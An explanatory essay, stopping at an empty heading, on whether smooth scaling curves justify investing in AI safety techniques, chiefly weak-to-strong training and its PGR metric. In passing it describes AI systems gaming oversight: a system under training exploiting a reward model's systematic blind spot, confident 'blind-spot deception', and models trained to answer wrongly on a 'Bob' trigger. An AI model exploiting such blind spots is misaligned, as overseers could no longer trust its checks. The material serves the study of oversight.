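# Clean scaling curves as grounds for investing in AI safety techniques

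## What a scaling curve claims about a safety technique

A scaling curve plots a technique's performance against a quantity that grows, such as the computing power used in training, the size of a model or the strength of an opponent. Companies that build large language models (such as GPT-4 or Claude) have used these curves since about 2020 to forecast how a bigger model will perform before they pay for it. Between December 2023 and the middle of 2024, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, University College London and elsewhere published similar curves for three AI safety techniques, which aim to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

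Clean scaling curves are appealing because a safety technique has to work on AI systems more capable than the ones its inventors can test it on, and a score that improves smoothly across today's models looks like evidence about future models. Whether that evidence justifies money and staff depends on several assumptions, mostly about things that are not on the plot.

### Power laws and straight lines

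Most of these curves roughly follow a power law, a formula in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. The best-known example comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who trained many language models of different sizes and recorded each one's loss. Loss is a penalty for bad predictions of the next piece of text, so lower is better. For models of the best size for their budget, they fitted

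$$L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1\times 10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where $C$ is training compute in petaflop/s-days (one of these is about $8.6\times10^{19}$ arithmetic operations).

At $C=1$, the loss is about 2.66. It falls to 2.37 with ten times the compute and 2.11 with a hundred times. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89. Halving the loss therefore takes $2^{20}$ times the compute, or roughly a million times.

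Taking logarithms of both sides turns the formula into $\log L = 0.05\log(3.1\times10^8) - 0.05\log C$, the equation of a straight line with slope $-0.05$. This is why researchers draw scaling curves on log-log axes, where equal distances represent equal ratios. The straight line hides how quickly the required compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute requires adding ten times as much as the previous one did, and lowers the loss by a smaller absolute amount.

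A pure power law also falls towards zero for ever, which real quantities seldom do. Even a perfect predictor cannot always guess the next word, so Kaplan and colleagues noted that their own trend had to level off somewhere. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the levelling-off into the formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

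Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), $D$ is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and $E$ is a constant floor that remains however large $N$ and $D$ get. Because of this floor, only the excess above $E$ can fall along a straight line.

The trouble is that a floor may be nearly invisible in the data. Suppose a second law has a floor at 1.2 and agrees with the formula above at 1 and at 100 petaflop/s-days:

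| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss, no floor | Loss, floor at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.06 | 1.42 |

Someone who had measured only the first three rows would see the two laws differ by less than one per cent, but in the last row they differ by a third. The floor here is invented, but anyone who extends a fitted line faces the same problem.

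### How smooth curves became a reason to spend

Some of the trends that Kaplan and colleagues reported held across more than seven orders of magnitude, and details such as a model's depth or width hardly mattered. They concluded that larger models would continue to perform better, and the industry acted on this. By 2022, according to Hoffmann and colleagues, developers were training larger and larger models "expecting performance improvements", and the largest models with a standard (dense) design had passed 500 billion parameters.

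The curve was a good guide to whether more compute would help, but a poorer guide to how to divide it between model size and training data. Given ten times the compute, the 2020 formulas recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and also got smooth curves, but found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of the same number of training tokens and the same learning-rate schedule for every model, which made short training runs look worse than they needed to be. To test the new advice, they trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on the same compute budget that DeepMind had used for the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much data and did better across a large range of tests.

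The correction didn't reduce general confidence in scaling curves, and it probably shouldn't have, since it made them more useful. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that one can apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". As recently as November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that perplexity (loss in another unit) serve as a common yardstick for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards. So when a safety researcher shows a straight line on log-log axes, the audience has good reason to associate it with investments that paid off.

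### Three techniques and their axes

Weak-to-strong training addresses the problem of supervising models more capable than their supervisors. Developers steer current models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's behaviour and training reinforces what they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ask what happens when a model writes a million lines of complicated code that no human can reliably check. Lacking a superhuman model to experiment on, they put a small model in the human's place. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the strong model on correct labels, and its score after that training is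 the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the small model's score and that ceiling that the strong model closes when trained on the small model's labels. If the small model scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the strong model reaches 75% with the small model's labels, PGR is 0.5. The curve plots the strong model's test accuracy, or the PGR computed from it, against its pretraining compute.

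Sparse autoencoders are meant to help people see what goes on inside a language model. Anyone with access to the model can record its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes on the way to an answer, but people can't read these lists. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of items, called latents, and rewrites each list as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each latent matches one concept people understand, so that an overseer could notice, for instance, when a model is representing deception. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4. The horizontal axis of the scaling curves is the compute used to train the autoencoder, or the number of latents.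 On the vertical axis, Gao and colleagues plot reconstruction error, the distance between the rebuilt activations and the originals, while Templeton and colleagues plot a training loss that adds a penalty for using many latents at once.

Debate is meant for a judge who knows less than the AI systems being judged. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and the judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018, on the assumption that it is easier to argue for the truth than for a lie in such a contest. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested it with questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The paper compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. Its curve plots the judge's accuracy against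 the debaters' persuasiveness, which is expressed as an Elo rating of the kind used in chess and calculated from how often a judge sides with each debater. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated debater.

### Four premises between the curve and the budget

In each case the vertical axis shows a proxy metric, a quantity researchers can measure that stands in for a benefit they cannot yet measure. That benefit is the technique's safety value, meaning how much more it helps people reduce risk than the best simpler alternative does. If a sparse autoencoder detects deception but a linear probe (a simple classifier trained directly on the activations) does too, the autoencoder has added nothing for that purpose, however good its reconstructions are.

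With these terms, the argument from a curve to an investment looks like this:

1. The metric improved smoothly over the range tested.
2. The trend continues to the models that matter.
3. The metric tracks safety value there.
4. Extra money moves the technique along the curve.
5. Therefore, extra money spent on the technique will buy more safety on the models that matter.

The conclusion needs all four premises. Without a smooth improvement, there is no trend to extend. If the trend stops before it reaches the models that motivated the work, more spending brings no further improvement on those models. If the metric no longer tracks safety value, it can keep improving while risk stays the same. And if money does not move the technique along the curve, the curve can be accurate but irrelevant to the budget. Someone who is certain of premise 1, and gives each of the others a 70% chance assuming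 the ones before it hold, should put the chance that all four hold at about 34%. A technique could still deserve funding for reasons other than the curve, for example because a cheap experiment would settle whether it works.

The plot supports only premise 1. The other premises can fail even for language-model loss, the scaling curve with the longest record.

Extrapolating from a scaling curve assumes that the trend continues beyond the measured range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model and not as a universal theorem, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. Kaplan and colleagues found that, extended far enough, their law for compute predicted a lower loss than their law for data allowed, so at least one of them had to break down. They saw no bend in the measured range, but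 estimated that the laws would cross at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, and warned that either figure could be off by a factor of ten. It is still an open question where the loss would level off. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, include this unknown floor among the difficulties that Pachocki concedes in using perplexity as a measure.

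Progress can also be faster than a trend predicts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published losses fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Several years of steady progress were therefore a bad forecast of the following months. The paper's plot does not show that any law relating loss to compute has failed, because its horizontal axis is release date.

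Whether a metric tracks what we value is a separate question. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) left to later research whether a lower loss would mean better performance on relevant language tasks. Broadly it has, but with large exceptions. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that pretraining loss does not measure. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates that, for reasoning models with public weights, the capability score at constant perplexity still rose about half as fast as the score of the best such models.

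In those cases the proxy missed an improvement. For a safety technique, the worrying error is the opposite, where the plotted score improves but the protection does not. The researchers who drew the curves knew this. Templeton and colleagues call their loss "only a proxy for what we actually care about", which is interpretable features that explain a model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues also say that better reconstruction is not the end goal. Khan and colleagues say that their evidence comes from one domain, and that greater access to information is only one way a future model might be stronger than its supervisor.

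The premise that more money moves a technique along the horizontal axis gets the least attention, perhaps because it seems too obvious to state for language models. Even there, the power laws of 2020 held for each factor only when the other factors were not the bottleneck, and Chinchilla showed, in part, that developers had been paying for more parameters when they needed more training data. The premise is less obvious still for safety techniques, because their horizontal axes measure different things. More money does buy a larger sparse autoencoder. But the horizontal axis for weak-to-strong training is the pretraining compute of the strong model, which a developer pays for anyway to get a better product. A safety team spends its budget on finding better training methods, and a better method produces a new curve rather than a point further along the old one. The plot can help show whether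 the technique holds up as models grow, but not what another million dollars would achieve. Debate falls in between. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive partly by choosing better underlying models and partly by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one most likely to convince. A larger computing budget buys more versions, but someone still has to measure how much persuasiveness each one adds.

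### Planning a run and funding a technique

People use scaling curves for two purposes, and a curve can be good enough for one but provide weak support for the other.

One use of a scaling curve is to plan a training run. Templeton and colleagues had already decided to train sparse autoencoders and needed to know how long to train the largest, which had about 34 million latents. They varied the number of latents and training steps in smaller runs, fitted power laws to the best combinations, and used the fits to set the length of the big run and narrow the range of learning rates to try. Chinchilla was planned in a similar way, but with a bolder extrapolation. In one of the three methods behind its design, the largest experiments used $3\times10^{21}$ operations, and training the final model took nearly 200 times that.

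Planning the next run from a scaling curve requires only weak assumptions. The trend has to hold only as far as that run, and the planner chooses how far to extrapolate. The metric has to rank two settings of the same technique correctly, which it may well do even if it is a poor measure of how useful the technique is. The budget is fixed, so the planner only has to decide how to divide it. When the run ends, the team can check the prediction by comparing the actual loss with the predicted loss.

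Even then, a scaling curve only supports conclusions about the quantity it measures. The Chinchilla study's rule of thumb, about 20 training tokens per parameter, gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how some developers deliberately go far above that ratio because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

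The other use of a scaling curve is to argue that a whole technique deserves funding, which requires all four premises at full strength. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), by then Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a similar distinction about the loss curve he helped to make famous. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on AI development on it. Both uses rely on the same measurements, but the second requires them to represent much more.

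The two jobs also differ in how quickly mistakes become apparent. A badly planned run produces disappointing results within weeks or months, but a funding decision based on a metric that does not track safety can look successful for years, because the people who made it will check progress against the same metric, which will keep improving.

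## Working out what the weak-to-strong metric measures

Researchers calculate PGR from three test scores, so checking a weak-to-strong curve starts with how they produced each score. Burns and colleagues worked with OpenAI's base models, which have gone through pretraining but no further training to follow instructions. The models shared GPT-4's general design and pretraining data. Their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, so the largest used about ten million times as much as the smallest. For each task, the three scores are the test accuracies of the small model (the weak supervisor), the larger model trained on its labels (the student) and a copy of the larger model trained on correct labels (the strong ceiling). The supervisor labelled only questions that it had not seen in its own training, and on the language tasks its labels were probabilities, such as a 70% chance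 that an answer is right. As a formula, PGR is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0. In a February 2024 talk, Burns and colleagues gave the example of a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 (a 2019 model) with about 62% accuracy and a GPT-4 ceiling of about 90%, which leaves about 28 percentage points for the student to recover.

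All three scores require a test set with known answers, so PGR can be computed only for tasks that people can already check. The technique is meant for tasks that they can't check.

### Only one of three curves slopes upwards

Burns and colleagues ran the procedure in three main settings. The first used 22 language datasets on topics such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, converted to yes-or-no questions so that guessing would score 50%. In the chess setting, models had to name the best next move in a puzzle. In the reward modelling setting, they had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses a human rater had preferred. This setting is the closest to the intended safety use, because reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a chatbot to raise the score it gets from a reward model.

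| Setting | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Trend as the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks (median) | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to about 40% or more when the gap is small | Falls |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Roughly flat |

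The trends in the last column hold the supervisor fixed. This comparison matters for an investment because human overseers will stay roughly as capable as they are while the models they supervise improve. Only the language tasks had a curve that improved with model size, and someone who saw that curve alone would expect weak-to-strong training to get better as models grow. The chess curve would lead them to expect the reverse, and the reward modelling curve gives little reason to expect much at any size.

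The students still beat their supervisors in almost all settings, which was a real discovery because the training only rewarded them for copying the supervisors' labels. The researchers' explanation is that a large pretrained model already represents most of what it needs for the task, so the weak labels mainly have to indicate which task is wanted.

Whether a curve looks encouraging can also depend on what its vertical axis measures. In a smaller experiment on image recognition, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, a 2012 model with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise two stronger vision models. The weaker student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the stronger reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. Accuracy was higher with the stronger student, but PGR fell from about 58% to about 42% because the ceiling rose more than the student's accuracy did. Accuracy is the better measure for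 someone who wants a usable classifier, while PGR is better for someone worried about how much of a model's ability the overseer fails to draw out. The choice makes little difference for chess, because the accuracy curves with the smallest supervisors were also flat.

### Improved training methods and where they failed

Plain training pushes the student to match its supervisor, mistakes included. To weaken that push, Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, which mixes the student's own opinion into the labels. For a yes-or-no question $x$ the training loss is

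$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\ (1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability for "yes", $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's, and $\hat f(x)$ is 1 if the student's probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when the student's probability equals the target, its second argument. Over the first fifth of training, the weight $\alpha$ rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

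Suppose the supervisor assigns "yes" a probability of 0.3 and a large student assigns it 0.8, which is above the threshold. Plain training would lower the student's probability towards 0.3. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the target becomes $0.25\times0.3 + 0.75\times1 = 0.825$, so training keeps the student's answer at "yes" and raises its probability slightly.

On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. This is the paper's most impressive result, but the method did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students. According to the talk by Burns and colleagues, it also hurt on two or three of the 22 datasets and did not help with reward modelling. The method adjusts its threshold so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", which suits test sets that the researchers had balanced in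 advance. They noted that this balancing is practical only for classification with few categories. An overseer screening code for sabotage would have to estimate what share of it is sabotaged, and might have only the weak supervisor's estimate to use.

The method helps when the student's own answer is more accurate than the label it overrides. That is plausible for a large model answering science questions and less so for a small one, which fits the pattern of results. For safety, the student's confident answers must also be honest. Burns and colleagues assumed this in their plan, expecting base models to be highly intelligent but to have no long-term goals, and so no reason to deceive their trainers.

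In another method, bootstrapping, the small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels new data for a larger one still, and so on up to the final student. The researchers tried it on chess with two intermediate sizes and 50,000 fresh puzzles at each step. Accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas with plain training it had levelled off, and PGR improved most for the larger students. The preliminary gains on language tasks were small, and there were none on reward modelling. Their explanation is that several small steps beat one large step only if PGR is higher for small gaps between supervisor and student, which was clearly true only in chess.

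A different method, generative finetuning, did help with reward modelling. Before training the student on the weak labels, the researchers trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, ignoring which responses people had preferred. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training. However, some of that text may have come from humans or stronger models, so the student may have seen examples of good responses that a real overseer could not provide.

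No single method worked in all three settings. The bar chart of the main results shows the best method for each setting, and anyone who wants to choose the same way needs a way to tell which method is best.

### Gains that depended on correct labels

The researchers could compare methods because they had the correct answers. They checked their student models against those answers many times while developing the methods, but held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end, which is a reasonable guard against tuning to the test. But an overseer of superhuman models wouldn't have correct answers to tune with, and would have to choose a method on easier tasks and hope it also works on harder ones.

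Burns and colleagues measured how much such knowledge can help in deciding when to stop training. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes, well before the end of the first pass through the data. Using correct labels to choose the best stopping point added about 5 points of PGR on reward modelling. On language tasks, it added about 15 points over training to the end and 10 points over stopping by agreement with the weak labels, which an overseer could actually do. Combined with generative finetuning, it raised PGR on reward modelling to roughly 30–40%. The researchers called using correct labels this way cheating and did not count it as a valid method, but they used it to show that imitating the supervisor was limiting the students. Adding the confidence loss reduced the benefit of early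 stopping on language tasks to about 5 points at large gaps.

Spending more on labelled data is a safe investment in most machine learning, but it may not be here. If the student had unlimited data and fitted it perfectly, it would copy its supervisor exactly and PGR would drop to zero. The researchers saw a milder form of this in practice, and in the talk they warned that more data can lower PGR.

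### The same ratio from different scores

PGR discards the size of the gap it measures. The hypothetical scores below give the same PGR twice:

| Weak | Student | Ceiling | Points gained | PGR | PGR if the student scores one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 84 | 90 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 81.6 | 82 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 1.30 |

In the first row weak-to-strong training prevents 24 errors in every 100 answers, and in the second it prevents fewer than two. Measurement error also affects PGR more when the gap is small. An error in the student's score changes PGR by that error divided by the gap, so a one-point error shifts PGR by about 0.03 when the gap is 30 points and by 0.5 when it is two. An error in the ceiling can change PGR even more. If the ceiling in the second row were measured at 81 instead of 82, PGR would be 1.6. Errors of one point are common. A model with a true accuracy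 of 80% will typically score about a point above or below that on a test of 1,600 questions.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) provides an extreme case. It trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then tested whether linear probes could recover the right answers from the models' activations. It scored the probes with a version of PGR. On one dataset the floor and the ceiling were both 0.64 to two decimal places, and PGR ranged from 5.38 to −23.80 depending on the probe. To limit the noise elsewhere, the paper averaged scores across models before taking the ratio. The metric has remained in use, for instance in a replication by the research group EleutherAI and in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which chose its pair of models partly because the gap between them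 was substantial.

The gap is usually smallest where the student is only slightly larger than its supervisor, so the leftmost points of a PGR curve tend to be the least reliable. These points can considerably change the slope of a fitted line. Anyone judging such a curve should ask for the three underlying scores at every point and the margin of error on each.

Taking the median PGR over the 22 language tasks was sensible, because a few tiny gaps can produce enormous ratios, but a median doesn't show how badly the worst tasks went. It is the midpoint between the eleventh and twelfth values, so ten tasks could have a PGR of zero, or of minus five, and the median could still be 0.8. The actual results were far better than that, but the confidence loss made results worse on two or three datasets, which had no visible effect on the headline median.

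Strong results on most tasks may be enough for a commercial product, but an overseer needs to know which tasks failed, because detecting a serious ethical violation matters more than judging the mood of a tweet. The 22 datasets included both kinds of question. Burns and colleagues plotted each dataset separately but replaced the names with random numbers for confidentiality, so readers can see that some tasks went badly but can't tell which ones.

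### Comparing the student with simpler alternatives

The PGR scale starts at the weak supervisor's score. But safety value, as defined earlier, depends on the best simpler alternative, which is often not the weak supervisor.

One alternative is to use the strong model without training it on weak labels. The chess models had seen many games during pretraining and could already suggest moves, and some students with much weaker supervisors performed worse than they had before training. PGR can look respectable even when this happens. If the supervisor scores 20%, the untrained strong model 40%, the trained student 35% and the ceiling 60%, PGR is 0.38, although training lowered the strong model's score by five points.

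Prompting with a few worked examples takes nearly as little effort. Burns and colleagues tested this on seven of the language tasks. For the largest models, five correct examples in the prompt were competitive with full training on many of those tasks. Even when the examples carried the weak supervisor's labels, prompting matched or beat plain weak-to-strong training for the largest students, although training with the confidence loss still did better in general. So on these tasks some of the recovered gap was easy to recover, and a specialised method's advantage was smaller than its PGR suggests.

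An overseer may also have a small number of correct labels. For this case, *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical study of weak-to-strong training, adds a second metric called the outperforming ratio. It compares the errors of the weak-to-strong student with those of a strong model trained directly on the few correct labels. A value below 1 means direct training would be both more accurate and cheaper, whatever the PGR. A funder could reasonably ask for this number next to every PGR curve, because it is much closer to the choice an overseer with a limited budget would face.

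### Random and systematic errors

PGR also treats all remaining errors alike. Two students that judge whether programs are safe could both be 84% accurate but make different kinds of mistakes. One errs at random, so an independent reviewer would catch many of its mistakes. The other errs only on programs with one kind of hidden backdoor, which it always approves. Their PGR is identical, but an attacker, or an AI system under training that earns rewards for passing the check, could learn to exploit the second student every time. Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of reward models but did not train a chatbot against them, which left open whether a student with high PGR would withstand this kind of exploitation.

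Their measurements suggest at least some systematic error. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which can only happen if the students repeat some of the supervisors' mistakes. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific check, which is to measure the share of the strong model's errors that it makes confidently while the weak model is close to undecided. The paper calls this "blind-spot deception", though the definition involves only confidence and correctness, not intent to deceive. Such errors deserve separate attention because a weak supervisor can give little guidance on those questions, and overall accuracy does not reveal how many there are.

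The pattern of the supervisor's mistakes matters just as much. Burns and colleagues tested this by making artificial labels with the same accuracy as a real weak model but different errors. They flipped labels at random in one version, on the longest questions in another, and on the questions where the strong ceiling model was least confident in a third. PGR varied widely between versions. In another test, on science questions, the supervisor used only part of the information available to the student, so the student could copy it perfectly and improved little on it. When they replaced those labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the student did much better because the errors had no pattern to learn and it could average them out.

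*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) explains the same effect mathematically for a simplified class of students. A student inherits the supervisor's errors that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, supervisors with the same average squared error, 5, and the same spread of errors produce a student error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The difference depends only on whether the supervisors' largest errors lie in a direction the student can represent. Human overseers as accurate as a small language model might therefore produce a much higher or lower PGR. To predict the PGR, a researcher would need to know what mistakes people make and how easily the student can learn them.

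### Imitation saliency and pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues identified two remaining differences between their experiments and the problem of supervising superhuman AI, and both could make the measured PGR too high.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" uses the term imitation saliency for one difference between its experiments and the future problem of humans supervising stronger models. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and write, because they learn from huge amounts of human text. A model trained on people's imperfect labels could then learn to output what those people would have answered, mistakes included, instead of the truth. The strong models in the experiments had no comparable training in predicting the mistakes of the small language models that supervised them.

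This seems to affect the slope as well as the level. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did, which the researchers had not expected, since a larger model has more capacity to copy. The lower agreement helps explain why PGR on the language tasks rose with student size, but the rise may therefore depend on something peculiar to the experiment. If larger models become better at imitating people, the same curve could flatten or turn down when the overseers are human.

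As an extreme test, the researchers made copying trivial by adding a sentence to each question that stated the weak supervisor's answer. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The margin of error on the 0.046 included zero. This shows that a method with a PGR near 0.8 can lose almost all of it when imitation becomes easy. The
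 numbers aren't a forecast for real use, because no overseer would include the answer with the question.

The other difference is pretraining leakage. The pretraining data contained text by people who could do the tasks well, such as forum discussions of similar science questions, so the strong models had already been trained on examples of good performance on many of the tasks. The weak labels only had to bring it out. Superhuman knowledge may never appear in the text a model is trained on. It might arise indirectly, for example through reinforcement learning, and be harder to draw out.

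The image experiment was partly a response to this concern. The strong vision models had learned from images without any labels, so they could not have seen the task performed, and PGR was still about 58% and 42%. This is good evidence that the effect does not depend entirely on leakage. However, people are good at recognising objects, so the experiment cannot show what would happen with knowledge that no person has.

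### What the authors concluded

OpenAI promoted the results with more confidence than the paper expressed. In the announcement, Burns and colleagues wrote that a GPT-2-level model could elicit "most of GPT-4's capabilities", meaning performance close to GPT-3.5's. They also acknowledged that the method still did not work on ChatGPT preference data. The announcement included a new $10 million grants programme for research on aligning superhuman AI.

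Burns and colleagues described their methods as "proofs-of-concept" that progress was possible, "rather than practical solutions we recommend deploying today". They presented the setup as an important contribution because it let researchers run quick experiments on a problem they had mostly studied in theory. One of the main findings in the paper's December 2023 version was that an existing method, plain reinforcement learning from human feedback, "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work". They changed "will likely" to "may" in the version for a 2024 machine learning conference.

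There was a fair case for funding more research that did not depend on the slope of any curve. A cheap experiment had shown a surprising effect, simple changes had made it much larger on some tasks, and nobody yet understood why reward modelling was so much harder. The researchers' plan also required less extrapolation than the phrase "superhuman AI" might suggest. They hoped to align a first, moderately superhuman model that could take over alignment research. As an example, they said they might need to bridge a gap of at most four orders of magnitude of effective compute. Their experiments had covered seven, though with small language models standing in for the human overseers.

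The paper is more cautious about extending the curves themselves. It lists as an open scientific question whether scaling laws can reliably extrapolate generalisation error across many orders of magnitude.

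## Retesting weak-to-strong training on new data and a production model

A high PGR on one pair of models justifies investment only if it carries over to other models, other data and eventually the systems that companies deploy. The simplest check is to repeat the experiment with different models and data. EleutherAI did this with openly available models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B (half a billion parameters) to supervise Llama 3 8B (8 billion) on 25 language datasets, including the 22 from the original study. PGR was positive on 21 of the 25. On the other four, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model were all almost perfect, which left no gap to recover.

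So the basic effect replicates. The confidence loss, which produced the most impressive number in the original paper, held up less well. It beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but two significance tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so a useless method would do at least this well about 14% or 8% of the time, depending on the test. A fair coin would land heads at least 16 times in 21 only about 1.3% of the time, but the tests also accounted for the size of each difference, and the losses tended to be larger than the gains. The result doesn't contradict Burns and colleagues, whose curves show little benefit from the confidence loss at the model sizes EleutherAI used.

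EleutherAI also tried other ways to improve on plain training, but none helped consistently. The researchers had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels, repeating the process twice. They also tried two more loss functions and trained simple classifiers on the student's activations. They used these classifiers to answer the questions directly, to relabel the data, or to discard the 10% of examples where the classifier disagreed most with the supervisor, but the classifiers did badly on many datasets. EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If that is right, funding work on better training methods would achieve little at this scale, however good the original curve looks.

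### Unfamiliar and unbalanced data

In these experiments the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had been trained on. Human overseers won't always have that advantage. For example, a radiologist who is used to one scanner may misread images from another. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested how the student performs when the supervisor labels unfamiliar data. They started from the earlier image recognition experiment, in which AlexNet supervises a much stronger vision model. On ordinary photographs the supervisor scored 54.9%, the student 66.8% and the ceiling model 74.5%, a PGR of about 61%. When the supervisor labelled images that were out of distribution, meaning that they differed in kind from its training data, the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 types of image corruption.

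They also used three image collections in which the shift arises naturally, from new camera locations, new hospitals or later dates. On these, plain training recovered an average of 1.8% of the gap. The drop may be partly due to the larger gap, which averaged about 36 points on these collections and 20 on the ordinary photographs. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) also found that PGR on the ordinary photographs was high when the supervisor's performance was close to the student's ceiling and limited when it was further below.

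Weak-to-strong training held up better on language tasks. PGR with plain training was between 11% and 50% on product reviews from new reviewers, about 18% on medical exam questions from another country, and 22% and 41% on two tests of preference training. In the first of these preference tests, PGR was 23% without the shift and 22% with it, but the shifted version had three times as much training data, which may have hidden some of the damage from the shift.

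To make the method more robust, Jeon and colleagues used several supervisors. They first trained the student on examples where all the supervisors agreed, then let it learn how much weight to give each one. Encouragingly, the student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor without seeing any correct labels. On the shifted images, a simple average of three supervisors gave a PGR of 10.4%, and the new method raised it to 16.1%. The paper reports this as a 55% improvement, which is correct as a ratio, but 84% of the gap remained unrecovered.

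Familiar data can mislead a supervisor too, if they contain a spurious correlation. In a collection of bird photographs where most water birds appear over water, a model can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird, and then fail on the minority of pictures that break the pattern. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analysed this mathematically. Write $\eta_\ell$ for the minority's share of the supervisor's training data, $\eta_u$ for its share of the data the supervisor labels for the student, and $\eta_t$ for its share of the test. In their simplified model, with plenty of data to label and a student that represents the background very differently from its supervisor, the student's improvement over the supervisor is proportional to

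$$k + M\left[(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2 - (\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2\right]$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the supervisor mixes up background and object, and $M$ measures how sharply the two groups differ in the supervisor's representation. With $k=1$, $M=20$, a supervisor trained on 40% minority examples and a balanced test set, the expression is 1.2 if the student's data also contain 40% minority examples. If they contain 10%, it is −0.6, so the student ends up worse than its supervisor, and more data of the same kind won't help.

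Tests on four image datasets broadly agreed with the theory. When the supervisor had learned from the original, heavily skewed data, the student's average gain was positive on equally skewed data and shrank as the student's data became more balanced. This is a problem because balancing a dataset is normally a remedy for bias. Liu and colleagues partly fixed it by retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss that penalizes disagreement with the labels less harshly. Retraining improved accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, by averages of 4% to 12% depending on the dataset.

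### Errors where the supervisor cannot see them

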